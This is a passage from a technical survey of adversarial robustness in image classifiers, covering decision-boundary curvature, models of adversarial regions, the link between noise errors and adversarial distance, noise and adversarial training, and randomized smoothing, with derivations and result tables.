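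Let $F = f_i - f_j$ be the difference between the score of the image's own class and that of a rival, so the boundary between the two is where $F = 0$. At a boundary point, the gradient $g = \nabla F$ is perpendicular to the boundary. Now take a step of length $s$ in a direction $t$ that runs along the boundary. To first order, $F$ doesn't change, but its second derivatives change it by $\frac{1}{2}s^2\, t^\top H t$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the $d \times d$ matrix of second derivatives. Getting back to the boundary takes a move of about $\frac{1}{2}s^2\,|t^\top H t|/\|g\|_2$ along the gradient. A circle of radius $R$ departs from its tangent line by about $s^2/2R$, so the boundary bends like a circle whose inverse radius is the size of

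$$\kappa(t) = -\frac{t^\top H t}{\|g\|_2}.$$

With this sign, $\kappa$ is positive where the boundary bends around the image and negative where it bends away.

For the earlier example score, $f(x, y) = 1 - x - y^2$, the only non-zero second derivative is $-2$, with respect to $y$. At the boundary point $(1, 0)$, the gradient has length 1 and the boundary runs in the $y$ direction, so the curvature is 2 and the radius of curvature is 0.5. The image at $(0, 0)$ is a distance of 1 away, twice the radius, so $(1, 0)$ isn't its nearest boundary point. Paiton and colleagues note that a boundary can bend around an image at the nearest point only if the radius exceeds the distance. Otherwise, points to the side would be nearer.

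At each point, the boundary has $d - 1$ mutually perpendicular tangent directions. The principal curvatures are the curvatures along a particular set of these, the eigenvectors of $H$ with the gradient direction projected out, and they include the largest and smallest curvatures. Their average, the mean curvature, determines how much the boundary typically curves along a random tangent direction.

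Most of the principal curvatures can be zero. Suppose $F$ is a linear function plus the squares of 20 different weighted sums of the pixel values. Each square adds curvature only along the direction given by its weights. A CIFAR-10 boundary has 3,071 dimensions, so this one curves in at most 20 directions and is flat in at least 3,051. A trained network is far more complicated, but its boundary will show a similar pattern if the network's non-linear behaviour depends mainly on a few features.

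Measuring the boundary's curvature on a VGG network is difficult for two reasons. The first is that the network's scores are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero inside each piece and undefined where pieces meet. Researchers can instead compare gradients a short distance apart, though the result depends on the distance, or they can use a smoother network. Paiton and colleagues replaced the ReLU units with ELUs, which curve smoothly where ReLUs have a corner, and found little effect on accuracy. The second difficulty is the size of the Hessian, which has 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image and 22.7 billion, or about 90 gigabytes, for a 224 by 224 colour image.

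### Bends that different images share

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Frossard and Soatto (2018) studied these curvatures in *Empirical Study of the Topology and Geometry of Deep Networks*. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), who built on that work in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, report its finding that the boundary is nearly flat in most directions and that perturbations along these directions have little effect. The boundary bends significantly in the few remaining directions, many of which are the same for different images. DeepFool's perturbations have unusually large components in the directions where the boundary bends.

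The study also found that the boundary's mean curvature typically has the opposite sign when measured from the perturbed image instead of the original. DeepFool leaves the perturbed image just across the boundary, and a boundary that bends away from an image bends around any point just across it. Fawzi and his co-authors used this reversal to detect perturbed images and recover their original classes. The method depends on the perturbed image lying close to the boundary it crossed, so an attacker could probably avoid detection with a longer perturbation, perhaps by searching for an image that passes the curvature test.

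Paiton and colleagues later found that ordinarily trained networks tend to have negative mean curvature near natural images, so the boundary bends away from the image on average. Random noise should therefore be slightly less effective than it would be with a flat boundary. The 2016 VGG subspace searches differed from the flat-boundary prediction by about 4% in that direction, but such a small difference could have other causes.

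### Directions that serve both accuracy and attack

Jetley and colleagues studied what a network uses the directions in which the boundary curves for. For each class, they took images of other classes, used DeepFool to push each one to the boundary with the chosen class, and averaged the Hessians at those points. The eigenvectors of the average gave directions ranked from most to least curved. As published, their algorithm doesn't remove the gradient direction or divide by the gradient's length, so it ranks directions by the curvature of the scores, which only approximates the boundary's curvature.

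Moving an image either way along the most positively curved directions raised the score of the chosen class until it overtook the others. Moving along negatively curved directions took images out of the class, and moving along flat ones had almost no effect over a wide range. Adding a faint diamond pattern made one CIFAR-10 network classify a deer as a frog, and the same pattern worked on many other images. Plots of the frog score against the pattern's strength had nearly the same shape for every image, but were shifted up or down. To a good approximation, the network therefore adds this direction's contribution to the contribution from the rest of the image.

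Next, Jetley and colleagues kept only the part of each image that lay within a chosen set of directions. A fairly small number of the most curved directions was often enough for the network to classify about as well as it could, while the flattest directions helped little until nearly all of them were included. DeepFool, fast gradient sign method and universal perturbations were concentrated in the same directions that helped classification. When they confined DeepFool to various subspaces, it found short perturbations only in those that also captured the recognisable content of the images.

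This last result conflicts with Tanay and Griffin's explanation, in which the boundary tilts towards directions where natural images hardly vary. If that were the main cause, DeepFool should work well in subspaces that contain little of the images. Moosavi Dezfooli's frequency test on ResNet-50 also supports Jetley and colleagues, since that network was most sensitive to smooth patterns, which make up most of a natural image. But the removal experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because a person couldn't classify an image stripped of its content either. Poor accuracy in the flat directions may partly reflect how little of the image they contain.

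Jetley and colleagues tested whether discarding directions protects AlexNet on ImageNet. They shrank 2,000 images and enlarged them again, which removes fine detail, and then tried DeepFool perturbations computed without this step. The table shows the share of images whose predicted class changed with perturbations at their original length and at multiples of it.

| Shrunk to (pixels per side) | Accuracy on clean images | Original length | Twice | 5 times | 10 times |
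|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 227 (unchanged) | 57.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 55.8% | 32.8% | 77.3% | 94.4% | 97.7% |
| 150 | 53.5% | 35.6% | 58.4% | 89.3% | 95.7% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 41.7% | 49.3% | 74.8% | 88.3% |

Shrinking the images to 200 pixels seems to stop two-thirds of the attacks and lowers accuracy by two points, but doubling the length of the perturbations restores most of their effect. Perturbations ten times the original length still have only about 2% of the norm of a typical image. An attack designed for the shrunken images works even better. Jetley and colleagues concluded that any defence that suppresses the vulnerable directions must lose accuracy. Their results support this for networks that have already been trained, but a network trained differently might rely on other directions.

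Jetley and colleagues' AlexNet figures also help explain why earlier studies implied DeepFool lengths as different as 135 and about 52, on the 0 to 255 scale, for CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. They report an average image norm of 26,799 after subtracting the mean image, and an average DeepFool length of 64. With that norm, DeepFool's published ratio of 0.0027 gives a length of 72 instead of 135, so the original averages probably used mean-subtracted images.

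### Fifty perpendicular directions

An image's shortest adversarial perturbation doesn't show how many others are nearly as short. Paiton and colleagues counted them for 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. After finding the shortest perturbation they could, they searched for the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50. They did this for two residual networks, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, each with and without adversarial training.

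The table converts their accuracy figures for ResNet-50 into the number of images, out of 100, that changed class within a given length.

| Length limit | Ordinary training, 1st direction | 2nd | 10th | Adversarial training, 1st direction | 2nd | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
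| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 81 |

In the ordinary network, 89 images had ten perpendicular perturbations, each no longer than 0.25, that changed the predicted class. The search found all 50 directions for every image, and the perturbations became visible only beyond about the 50th. In the adversarially trained network, they became visible at about the 20th.

Finding 50 perpendicular directions suggests that the boundaries are curved. If a boundary is flat, any direction perpendicular to the shortest path runs parallel to the boundary and never reaches it. With nine rival classes and only flat boundaries, an exact search would therefore find at most nine directions. An optimiser that slightly missed the shortest path each time could find more, because later directions could still lead towards the same boundary.

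Paiton and colleagues also drew 100 random directions within each subspace and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The average distance grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions. For one image, it was only 0.093 in a subspace of 50 dimensions. They concluded that the boundary stays close throughout a large, continuous region, not just along the directions their search had found.

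However, these averages include only directions in which the image reached the boundary before any pixel value left its legal range. The excluded directions, as many as 60% for the ordinary network and 40% for the adversarially trained one, are presumably those in which the boundary is farthest away. The search also guarantees a nearby boundary on only one side of each axis, and a random direction points toward the other side on about half of the axes. The boundary is therefore close to the image in many directions within the subspace, but not in all of them.

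On MNIST, the search found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the images. Most pixels in those images are already close to black or white, which limits how they can change. The number of directions in which a small change reaches the decision boundary therefore depends on the images as well as the network.

### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary's curvature for 50 of the images, at boundary points along the first ten directions. Every boundary point had some positive and some negative principal curvatures. The boundary bent much more within the subspaces their search had found than within random ones, which fits the earlier finding that attacks exploit the bent directions. The boundary also bent more near adversarial perturbations than at points between two test images.

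Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. This difference was smaller in random subspaces, so a comparison based on random directions alone would miss much of what adversarial training changes. Adversarial training also brought a wider mix of rival classes close to the image for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50 and six of the ten in WideResNet-70-16. The training method affected both distance and curvature more than the choice between these two architectures, though a smaller check on WideResNet-70-16 covered only ten images.

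Paiton and colleagues also tested several earlier curvature formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should equal the inverse of the radius. A formula from Poole and colleagues (2016), which projects the Hessian onto the boundary and divides by the gradient's length, had an average error of 0.1 on a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1. Paiton and colleagues argue that projecting the Hessian can't give the correct result.

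Their results suggest that the error is less serious. On every sphere they tested, it is exactly what one extra curvature of zero would cause. A boundary in $n$ dimensions has $n - 1$ principal curvatures, but the projected matrix has $n$ eigenvalues. The extra eigenvalue is a zero for the gradient direction, and the others are correct. The matrix for a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 eigenvalues, so one extra zero makes no practical difference.

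The formula in Moosavi Dezfooli's 2019 thesis has a more serious fault, because its projection doesn't scale the gradient to length 1. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 10, where the true curvature is 0.1, the formula's average error was 150,000. The mistake may be in the written formula and not in the experiments, and Paiton and colleagues accept that the earlier studies may have computed correct values for their own cases. Another formula from the same group leaves out the final division by the gradient's length. That would scale all the curvatures at a point by the same factor, without changing their signs or relative sizes. The finding that boundaries are mostly flat with a few sharp bends probably still holds, but the older absolute values are less trustworthy.

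The new formula, as printed, also seems to contain an error. One term in its matrix of second derivatives has the wrong index, so the matrix lacks the symmetry it must have. The sphere test can't reveal this because the mixed second derivatives of a sphere's equation are zero. First rotating the axes to line up with the gradient makes the faulty term vanish, so the measurements may well be unaffected.

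### The adversarial region as a spherical cap

Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, proposed a much simpler model. They assumed that only a perturbation's component along one adversarial direction affects the class, and that the class changes once, when this component exceeds a threshold $\gamma$. All perturbations of a fixed length $\epsilon$ form a sphere around the image, and those that change the class form a cap on this sphere, centred on the adversarial direction.

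This is another form of the flat boundary in the square-root law, with $\gamma$ as the adversarial distance. If $k$ perpendicular perturbations of length $\epsilon$ divide the adversarial direction equally, each has a component of $\epsilon/\sqrt{k}$ along it. Each component must reach $\gamma$ for the perturbations to succeed, so $k$ can be at most $(\epsilon/\gamma)^2$. At 2.5 times the minimum length, at most six can succeed.

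Paiton and colleagues' counts exceed this limit. For at least 43 of their images, the shortest perturbation was longer than 0.1, yet ten perpendicular perturbations had lengths of at most 0.25. A single flat boundary can't produce this pattern, unless the search badly overestimated the shortest perturbations. Liu and Wei allow for several caps around an image, which could belong to different rival classes. The counts therefore rule out only the version with a single cap.

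The model predicts that accuracy will drop abruptly as the perturbation enters the cap. To test this, Liu and Wei gradually turned perturbations of fixed l2 length from a random direction to an adversarial one, mixing the two directions in proportions $1 - \alpha$ and $\alpha$. They used a WideResNet-28-10 and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, with 100 random directions for each image. On average, accuracy fell from 75% to 25% as $\alpha$ rose by about 0.11, which they describe as a sharp transition. The drop was more gradual for a minority of images, which were so close to the boundary that even random perturbations of this length sometimes changed their class.

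The transition is much less sharp than the model predicts. In 3,072 dimensions, random directions differ so little in their component along the adversarial direction that the same drop should occur over a rise in $\alpha$ of at most 0.025. The boundary may bend, the attack may have missed the perpendicular direction, or the steps in $\alpha$ may have been too coarse to show a sharper drop. Liu and Wei also see a departure from a flat boundary in their results, and found that attacks exploit it.

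The model still explains why direction matters so much. Liu and Wei developed it to study a defence that, before classifying each image, cleans it with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise. The cleaning uses random numbers. Accuracy under attack was 23.7% when the attacker knew these numbers and 71.9% when they changed between the attack and the test. Perturbations computed with different random numbers had an average cosine similarity of only 0.08, so a perturbation made for one set usually fell outside the cap for another.

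### The set of images assigned to a class

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, looked beyond the neighbourhood of individual images. They considered the set of all possible images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient of the class probability until the confidence passed 90%. They then measured how many directions the samples spread over, using the participation ratio:

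$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the samples along the $j$-th principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation is in one direction and $d$ if it is equal in all of them.

The ratio was about 10 for natural CIFAR-10 images of one class and about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072, for samples from an ordinary WideResNet-28-10. On ImageNet, it was about 20 for natural images and over 130,000, out of 150,528, for samples from an ordinary ResNet-50. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those that resisted attacks better had lower ratios, down to about 250, and their class sets were farther from random starting points. Most samples looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as horses, dogs or deer. Salvatore and colleagues argue that these sets fill so much of the space that every image must be close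 to every class, and that robustness requires reducing the sets' dimension.

The sampling method makes this argument hard to assess. Uniform noise already varies almost equally in all directions. If a network is easy to fool, each sample needs to move only a short way from its starting point, so the samples keep the noise's high participation ratio. A high ratio may therefore result from short distances rather than cause them. With the text-matching network CLIP, even a meaningless string of letters gave about the same ratio as "a photo of a bedroom". Strictly speaking, each of these sets has the full dimension $d$, because a small enough change in any direction leaves the confidence above 90%.

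A simple model in the same study replaces the class set with a $d'$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in the space. For images of CIFAR-10's size, the expected squared distance from a random point to the ellipsoid falls from about 500 to about 50 as $d'$ rises. Even the smaller figure is a distance of about 7, nearly 80 times the median perturbation that SuperDeepFool found for a WideResNet-28-10, so the model doesn't explain why real images lie so close to a boundary.

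Tanay and Griffin's black and white half-images are a counterexample to the general claim. Each of the two classes fills half of the space, whatever its dimension, yet the nearest boundary is 35 away from any real image. The boundary is much closer to random noise, whose right half averages to mid-grey. This example may be unusual, since Salvatore and colleagues found that noise and natural images were at similar distances from the boundary in their networks. But it shows that a high dimension doesn't by itself make a classifier weak.

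### How far the accounts agree

All these studies suggest that adversarial regions are large and continuous, whereas Szegedy and colleagues guessed that they were scattered. Adding a little random noise to an image well inside one of these regions will usually leave it there. In 2018, Fawzi and his co-authors also found that the regions belonging to each class are connected, though not convex.

The main disagreement is about how much the boundary's curvature matters. In the cap model, a small adversarial distance is enough to explain an attack, and curvature is a minor correction. Jetley and colleagues and Paiton and colleagues instead find that a network is most vulnerable in the directions where the boundary curves. Both accounts can be partly right. A nearly flat boundary explains why the shortest path to it is so much shorter than a path in a random direction, and curvature helps explain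 why there are so many other short paths. Adversarial training both flattens the boundary and moves it away from the image, so these experiments can't separate the effects of these two changes.

### From CIFAR-10 to VGG networks

The CIFAR-10 numbers shouldn't be applied to VGG networks on ImageNet. A 224 by 224 image has 49 times as many input values and 999 rival classes instead of nine, so there could be many more short perpendicular routes. Paiton and colleagues also measured curvature on networks with smooth ELU units, which VGG networks don't have.

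The finding that there are a few shared, vulnerable directions is much more likely to hold for VGG networks, because AlexNet, which Jetley and colleagues tested on ImageNet, has nearly the same design as VGG-F. Universal perturbations also fool VGG-F, VGG-16 and VGG-19, which is further evidence that these networks have such directions.

The 2016 subspace searches show that the boundaries of VGG-F and VGG-19 are close to flat on average, but they can't rule out sharp bends. A random subspace of dimension $d/100$ captures only about 1% of the squared length of any particular direction, so a few bends as strong as those on CIFAR-10 would barely affect the results.

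## What noise tests reveal about adversarial weakness

A noise test is much easier to run than a good attack, so it would be convenient if errors under noise showed how close the decision boundary is. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that they largely do, and that errors under noise and nearby adversarial images are two signs of the same fault. *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) argues that a network can pass thousands of noise tests while an adversarial image lies close by. The two positions are more compatible than they seem.

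### From an error rate to a distance

For a flat boundary at distance $r$, noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ produces errors at the rate $\mu = \Phi(-r/\sigma)$. Ford and colleagues used this formula in reverse:

$$r = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

If noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ causes errors in 1% of draws, the boundary is at a distance of 0.23. On CIFAR-10, that noise has a length of about 5.5, which implies an adversarial perturbation 24 times shorter than the noise.

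To test the formula on real networks, they found the $\sigma$ at which noise causes errors 1% of the time for each test image. They compared it with the distance to the nearest error they could find by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated small steps up the gradient of the loss while keeping the perturbation within a fixed limit. The networks were wide residual networks for CIFAR-10 and Inception-v3 for ImageNet, trained with and without noise. One CIFAR-10 network was trained adversarially.

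Most images lay close to the line $r = 2.33\sigma$ that a flat boundary would give. The adversarially trained network deviated most from this line, towards larger distances. PGD gives upper bounds on the distances, so some true distances may fall below the line.

The formula works less well for individual images. In one example, the classifier labeled a panda image as a miniature poodle in 0.1% of draws of noise with $\sigma = 0.08$, from which the formula predicts a boundary at a distance of 0.246. An attack aimed at the poodle class succeeded at 0.189. However, the share of draws labeled as one class doesn't indicate the distance to other classes, and an untargeted attack reached "indri", a kind of lemur, at 0.024.

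### The isoperimetric argument

Ford and colleagues also used a theorem that assumes nothing about the network. Take an image $x$ and Gaussian noise $n$, and let $E$ be any set of inputs that contains a share $\mu$ of the noisy images, with $\mu$ below one half. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, for any length $t$,

$$P\{\text{distance from } x+n \text{ to } E \le t\} \;\ge\; \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(\mu) + \frac{t}{\sigma}\right).$$

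Setting $t = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ makes the right-hand side one half, so at least half of the noisy images lie within a distance $t$ of an error. The flat-boundary formula gives the same distance.

The theorem resembles the fact that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any shape with a given area. Extending a set by $t$ in every direction increases its share of the noisy images. Among all sets that start with the same share, this share grows least for a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary). So for a given noise error rate, no error set can be farther from the noisy images than a half-space.

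The theorem limits how far typical noisy images are from an error, though, and gives no limit for the clean image. Suppose a classifier is right everywhere within a distance of 38.96 of a 224 by 224 colour image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with $\sigma = 0.1$ has a length of about 38.80, with a standard deviation of 0.07, so about 1% of draws cause errors. A typical noisy image is only 0.16 from an error, within the theorem's limit of 0.23, but the clean image is 38.96 away. The evidence linking noise errors to the adversarial distance of clean images therefore comes from the measurements, not from this theorem.

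Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image and attacked every copy with 200 steps of PGD. For all five networks, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error was already close to the theoretical limit, so the only way to move errors much farther away is to have fewer of them. For a median distance of 0.5 at $\sigma = 0.1$, the noise error rate would have to be below one in 3.5 million.

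*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) groups this work with several other arguments that adversarial examples follow from a non-zero error rate. The paper adds a limit on robustness that applies even to classifiers that make no ordinary test errors.

### Passing thousands of random tests

Sutton and colleagues start from the same flat boundary at distance $r$, but draw perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius $s$ around the image. In high dimensions, nearly all of these have a length close to $s$. They proved that the probability of a class change is at most

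$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{r^2}{s^2}\right)^{d/2},$$

which shrinks exponentially as $d$ grows if $r$ and $s$ stay fixed.

Sutton and colleagues then built a model of a classifier that is accurate and tolerates random noise but is vulnerable to adversarial perturbations. Each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1, with the centres 0.1 apart, and the boundary is the plane halfway between the centres. In high dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre, so almost every image lies about 0.05 from the boundary, on the correct side. With 10,000 dimensions and images spread evenly through the balls, the classifier makes fewer than two errors per million images, yet a perturbation only slightly longer than 0.05 can make it misclassify nearly any image. With 150,528 dimensions, random perturbations of length 2.5 would cause an error less than once in four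 million draws. They extended these results to other data distributions and to gently warped boundaries.

The experiments used small VGG-style networks trained to tell two classes apart. The CIFAR-10 version had six convolutional layers of 3 by 3 filters, with max-pooling after every second layer. The experiments also tested the standard VGG-19 and ResNet-50 on 20,480 ImageNet images. For each image, the attack computed a single gradient and tried 256 lengths along it, up to 5, to find the shortest that changed the predicted class. Each image whose predicted class the attack changed then received 2,000 random perturbations at each of several multiples of that shortest length.

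The last three columns of the table show the share of fooled images for which at least one of the 2,000 perturbations also caused a misclassification. The figures for the small networks are medians over pairs of classes.

| Test images | Accuracy | Fooled by the attack | Noise 2 times as long | 5 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.17% | 2.6% | 41% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.09% | 13% | 57% |
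| German traffic signs | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36% |
| ImageNet, VGG-19 | 66.5% | 97.1% | almost none | almost none | 1.4% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 70.8% | 94.2% | almost none | almost none | 2.5% |

The VGG-19 tests at the greatest noise length used about 26 million noisy images made from about 13,200 originals. About 98.6% of the originals passed every test, although the attack had fooled the network on each of them with a perturbation a tenth as long as the noise.

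### How many draws a test needs

When $d$ is large, the limit that Sutton and colleagues proved is almost exactly $\frac{1}{2}e^{-(r/\sigma)^2/2}$, a well-known upper bound on $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$. Here $\sigma = s/\sqrt{d}$ is the standard deviation of the noise on each input value. Both groups describe the same flat boundary, but Ford and colleagues hold $\sigma$ fixed, while Sutton and colleagues hold the total length fixed. Spreading a fixed length over more values weakens the noise on each one, which causes the exponential dependence on $d$. At a fixed $\sigma$, the number of draws needed doesn't depend on $d$.

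SuperDeepFool's median distance to the boundary for ResNet-50 is $r = 0.09$. For an image at that distance, noise with $\sigma = 0.0225$, or 6 grey levels, gives $r/\sigma = 4$ and changes the class in about one draw out of 31,600. If $\mu$ is the chance of an error in one draw, the chance of seeing no error in $N$ draws is $(1-\mu)^N$, which falls to 5% after about 94,600 draws. A test with 2,000 draws would find no error 94% of the time. The table gives the number of draws needed at other ratios.

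| $r/\sigma$ | Noise error rate | Draws for a 95% chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 18 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 131 |
| 3 | 0.13% | about 2,200 |
| 4 | 0.003% | about 94,600 |
| 5 | 0.00003% | about 10 million |
| 38.8 | about $10^{-329}$ | more than $10^{329}$ |

The last row is the ImageNet test with noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation. For $r = 0.09$, this noise has a standard deviation of only 0.6 grey levels, about 34 times weaker than the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C. Passing this test is therefore weak evidence of general tolerance to noise.

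An error-free test also gives only a weak bound on the distance. If 2,000 draws produce no errors, the error rate is below 0.15% with 95% confidence, so a flat boundary must be at least $2.97\sigma$ away. A million error-free draws would take 500 times the work and raise this bound by only about half, to $4.53\sigma$. Using stronger noise is far more efficient. Ford and colleagues increased $\sigma$ until 1% of draws failed, a rate that a few thousand draws can measure well, and inferred the distance from that $\sigma$.

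That inference depends on the decision boundary being nearly flat. A very thin error region could start right beside the image and contain almost none of the noisy copies, so no practical number of correctly classified noisy copies would rule it out.

The random perturbations in the small-network experiments caused far more errors than a flat boundary at the attack's distance would produce. For CIFAR-10 with noise ten times as long as the adversarial perturbation, $r/\sigma$ would be 5.5, and only one draw in 66 million should change the class. Yet 41% of the images changed class in at least one of 2,000 draws, probably because an attack using a single gradient overestimates the distance to the boundary. If its perturbations were typically 1.6 times too long, a flat boundary would produce about the observed share.

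Two example images suggest the same. For a photograph of a cat, the attack needed a perturbation of length 1.94, but 83 of the 2,000 random perturbations fooled the network. The formula then gives a distance of 0.61 to the boundary. For an aeroplane, the attack needed a length of 0.39, but four of the 2,000 random perturbations fooled the network, which implies a distance of 0.20. If a stronger attack confirmed these shorter distances, the noise tests would have given better estimates than the original attack did.

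Random noise can often push images across a nearby boundary if they have no margin. Sutton and colleagues showed this with two half-balls that touch along their flat faces. When the number of dimensions $d$ is large, an image is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ from the shared face, and a random perturbation of length 1 moves it towards or away from that face by about the same distance. Such a perturbation changes the class in about a quarter of draws, however large $d$ is. With a fixed margin, the error rate falls towards zero as $d$ grows. The researchers concluded that the margin, though desirable in itself, keeps random tests from revealing adversarial weakness.

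### Training with noise

If noise errors and adversarial examples have a common cause, training on noisy images should help with both. Sutton and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 by adding a random amount, up to a fixed limit, to every input value in every training image. The table shows their test results, averaged over nine pairs of classes.

| Limit on the noise per value | Accuracy | Fooled by the attack | Mean length of successful attacks |
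|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93% | 90% | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 92% | 94% | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 89% | 93% | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 84% | 90% | 1.01 |

Even the strongest noise barely changed the share of images on which the attack could fool the networks, and it lowered accuracy by nine points. With the weakest noise, successful attacks became 44% shorter, which suggests that the networks became easier to fool. Training with noise may also make gradients more informative, so that the single-gradient attack aims better, and these results can't separate the two effects. The small rise in attack length at the strongest noise is doubtful because, as Sutton and colleagues point out, the less accurate networks misclassify many of the images closest to the boundary, and the average leaves those out.

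Ford and colleagues got better results when they trained an Inception-v3 on ImageNet with Gaussian noise whose standard deviation varied at random between 0 and 0.4. Its accuracy on clean images fell only from 75.9% to 74.2%, while its average accuracy under ImageNet-C's Gaussian noise rose from 40.3% to 67.5%. They also found that noise training moderately increased adversarial distances.

This result counts against the claim by Sutton and colleagues that noise training seriously harms accuracy when the input dimension is high, because ImageNet images have far more values than CIFAR-10 images. The results probably differ because Sutton and colleagues added noise of nearly the same length to every training image, so their networks were never trained on almost clean images.

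The tolerance gained from noise training can be very narrow. The 67.5% applies to noise that Ford and colleagues generated themselves. On the benchmark's stored JPEG files, the noise-trained network scored 40.3%, against 36.6% for the ordinary one. At the highest severity, light compression cut its accuracy from 57% to 10%, although people can hardly see the difference. An evaluation that used only the stored files would have missed most of the improvement.

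Training on noise doesn't eliminate errors on noisy images either. A CIFAR-10 network that Ford and colleagues trained at $\sigma = 0.15$ classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly, but only 77.5% of noisy test images. The errors are also spread across many images. For a network trained and tested at $\sigma = 0.1$, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least one in a thousand. The flat-boundary formula implies that each of these images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

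### What adversarial training does to each tolerance

Adversarial training flattens the boundary and moves it away from the image. Ford and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it increased both the adversarial distance and the $\sigma$ of the noise that causes a 1% error rate. Noise training improved noise tolerance more than adversarial training did, but it improved the adversarial distance less. The table shows accuracy on four kinds of distorted CIFAR-10 images, averaged over five severities. Speckle noise is random noise that is stronger on brighter pixels.

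| Training | Speckle noise | Glass blur | Fog | Low contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.8% | 51.1% | 90.4% | 92.2% |
| Adversarial | 81.8% | 80.2% | 72.7% | 77.0% |
| Noise up to $\sigma = 0.1$ | 91.1% | 79.6% | 71.5% | 58.9% |

Both methods greatly improved accuracy under noise and glass blur but reduced it under fog and low contrast. A network can therefore become more tolerant of both random noise and adversarial perturbations while getting worse at handling other changes.

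On MNIST, by contrast, adversarial training reduced robustness to noise. A well-known adversarially trained network scored 78.2% under Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.3$, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary one. It had learned to convert each pixel to black or white with a threshold, which removes small changes, but strong noise pushes many pixels across the threshold. The network's response is too nonlinear for the flat-boundary formula to apply.

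### Noise as a check on defences

Ford and colleagues suggested using this connection to check defences against adversarial attacks. Many published defences make an attack fail by hiding the gradient without moving the boundary. Noise tests don't use gradients, so a defence that moves the boundary should also reduce noise errors. They tested several ImageNet defences that stronger attacks had already broken, including JPEG compression, reducing the number of grey levels, and randomly resizing and padding the image. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, so running this test would have given the inventors of these defences an early warning.

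The check can mislead in both directions. The MNIST network would fail it despite being robust to small changes in each pixel. The noise-trained Inception-v3 would pass it easily, although its adversarial distances had improved only moderately. If a claimed defence brings no improvement under noise, that is a good reason to distrust it, but a defence that does bring one still needs to be tested with a strong attack.

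### Turning noise error rates into a guarantee

Randomized smoothing uses noise to build a new classifier with a guaranteed tolerance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any classifier $f$ and define a smoothed classifier that returns the class $f$ chooses most often when Gaussian noise is added to the image. Let $p_A$ be the probability of the most common class and $p_B$ that of the runner-up. They proved that no perturbation shorter than

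$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer.

With two classes, $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. If the noise error rate is $\mu = 1 - p_A$, this equals $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, the same expression that Ford and colleagues used to estimate adversarial distance. The proof relies on a worst case. Among classifiers with the same $p_A$, one with a flat boundary perpendicular to the perturbation loses the most correct answers when the perturbation shifts the cloud of noisy images. A shift of length $\ell$ lowers its probability of a correct answer from $p_A$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \ell/\sigma)$, which stays above one half as long as $\ell$ is less than $R$. The formula can't be improved without further knowledge of $f$, because a flat boundary reaches the limit exactly.

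For example, if $f$ classifies 97.7% of noisy copies correctly at $\sigma = 0.25$, the guaranteed distance is $2\sigma = 0.5$. For a 224 by 224 image, the noise is about 97 units long, almost 200 times that distance.

The table shows the share of ImageNet images that Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier classified correctly with a guarantee that no perturbation shorter than the given length would change the result.

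| Guaranteed length | $\sigma$ | Correct with guarantee | Correct without guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 37% | 57% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1 | 12% | 44% |

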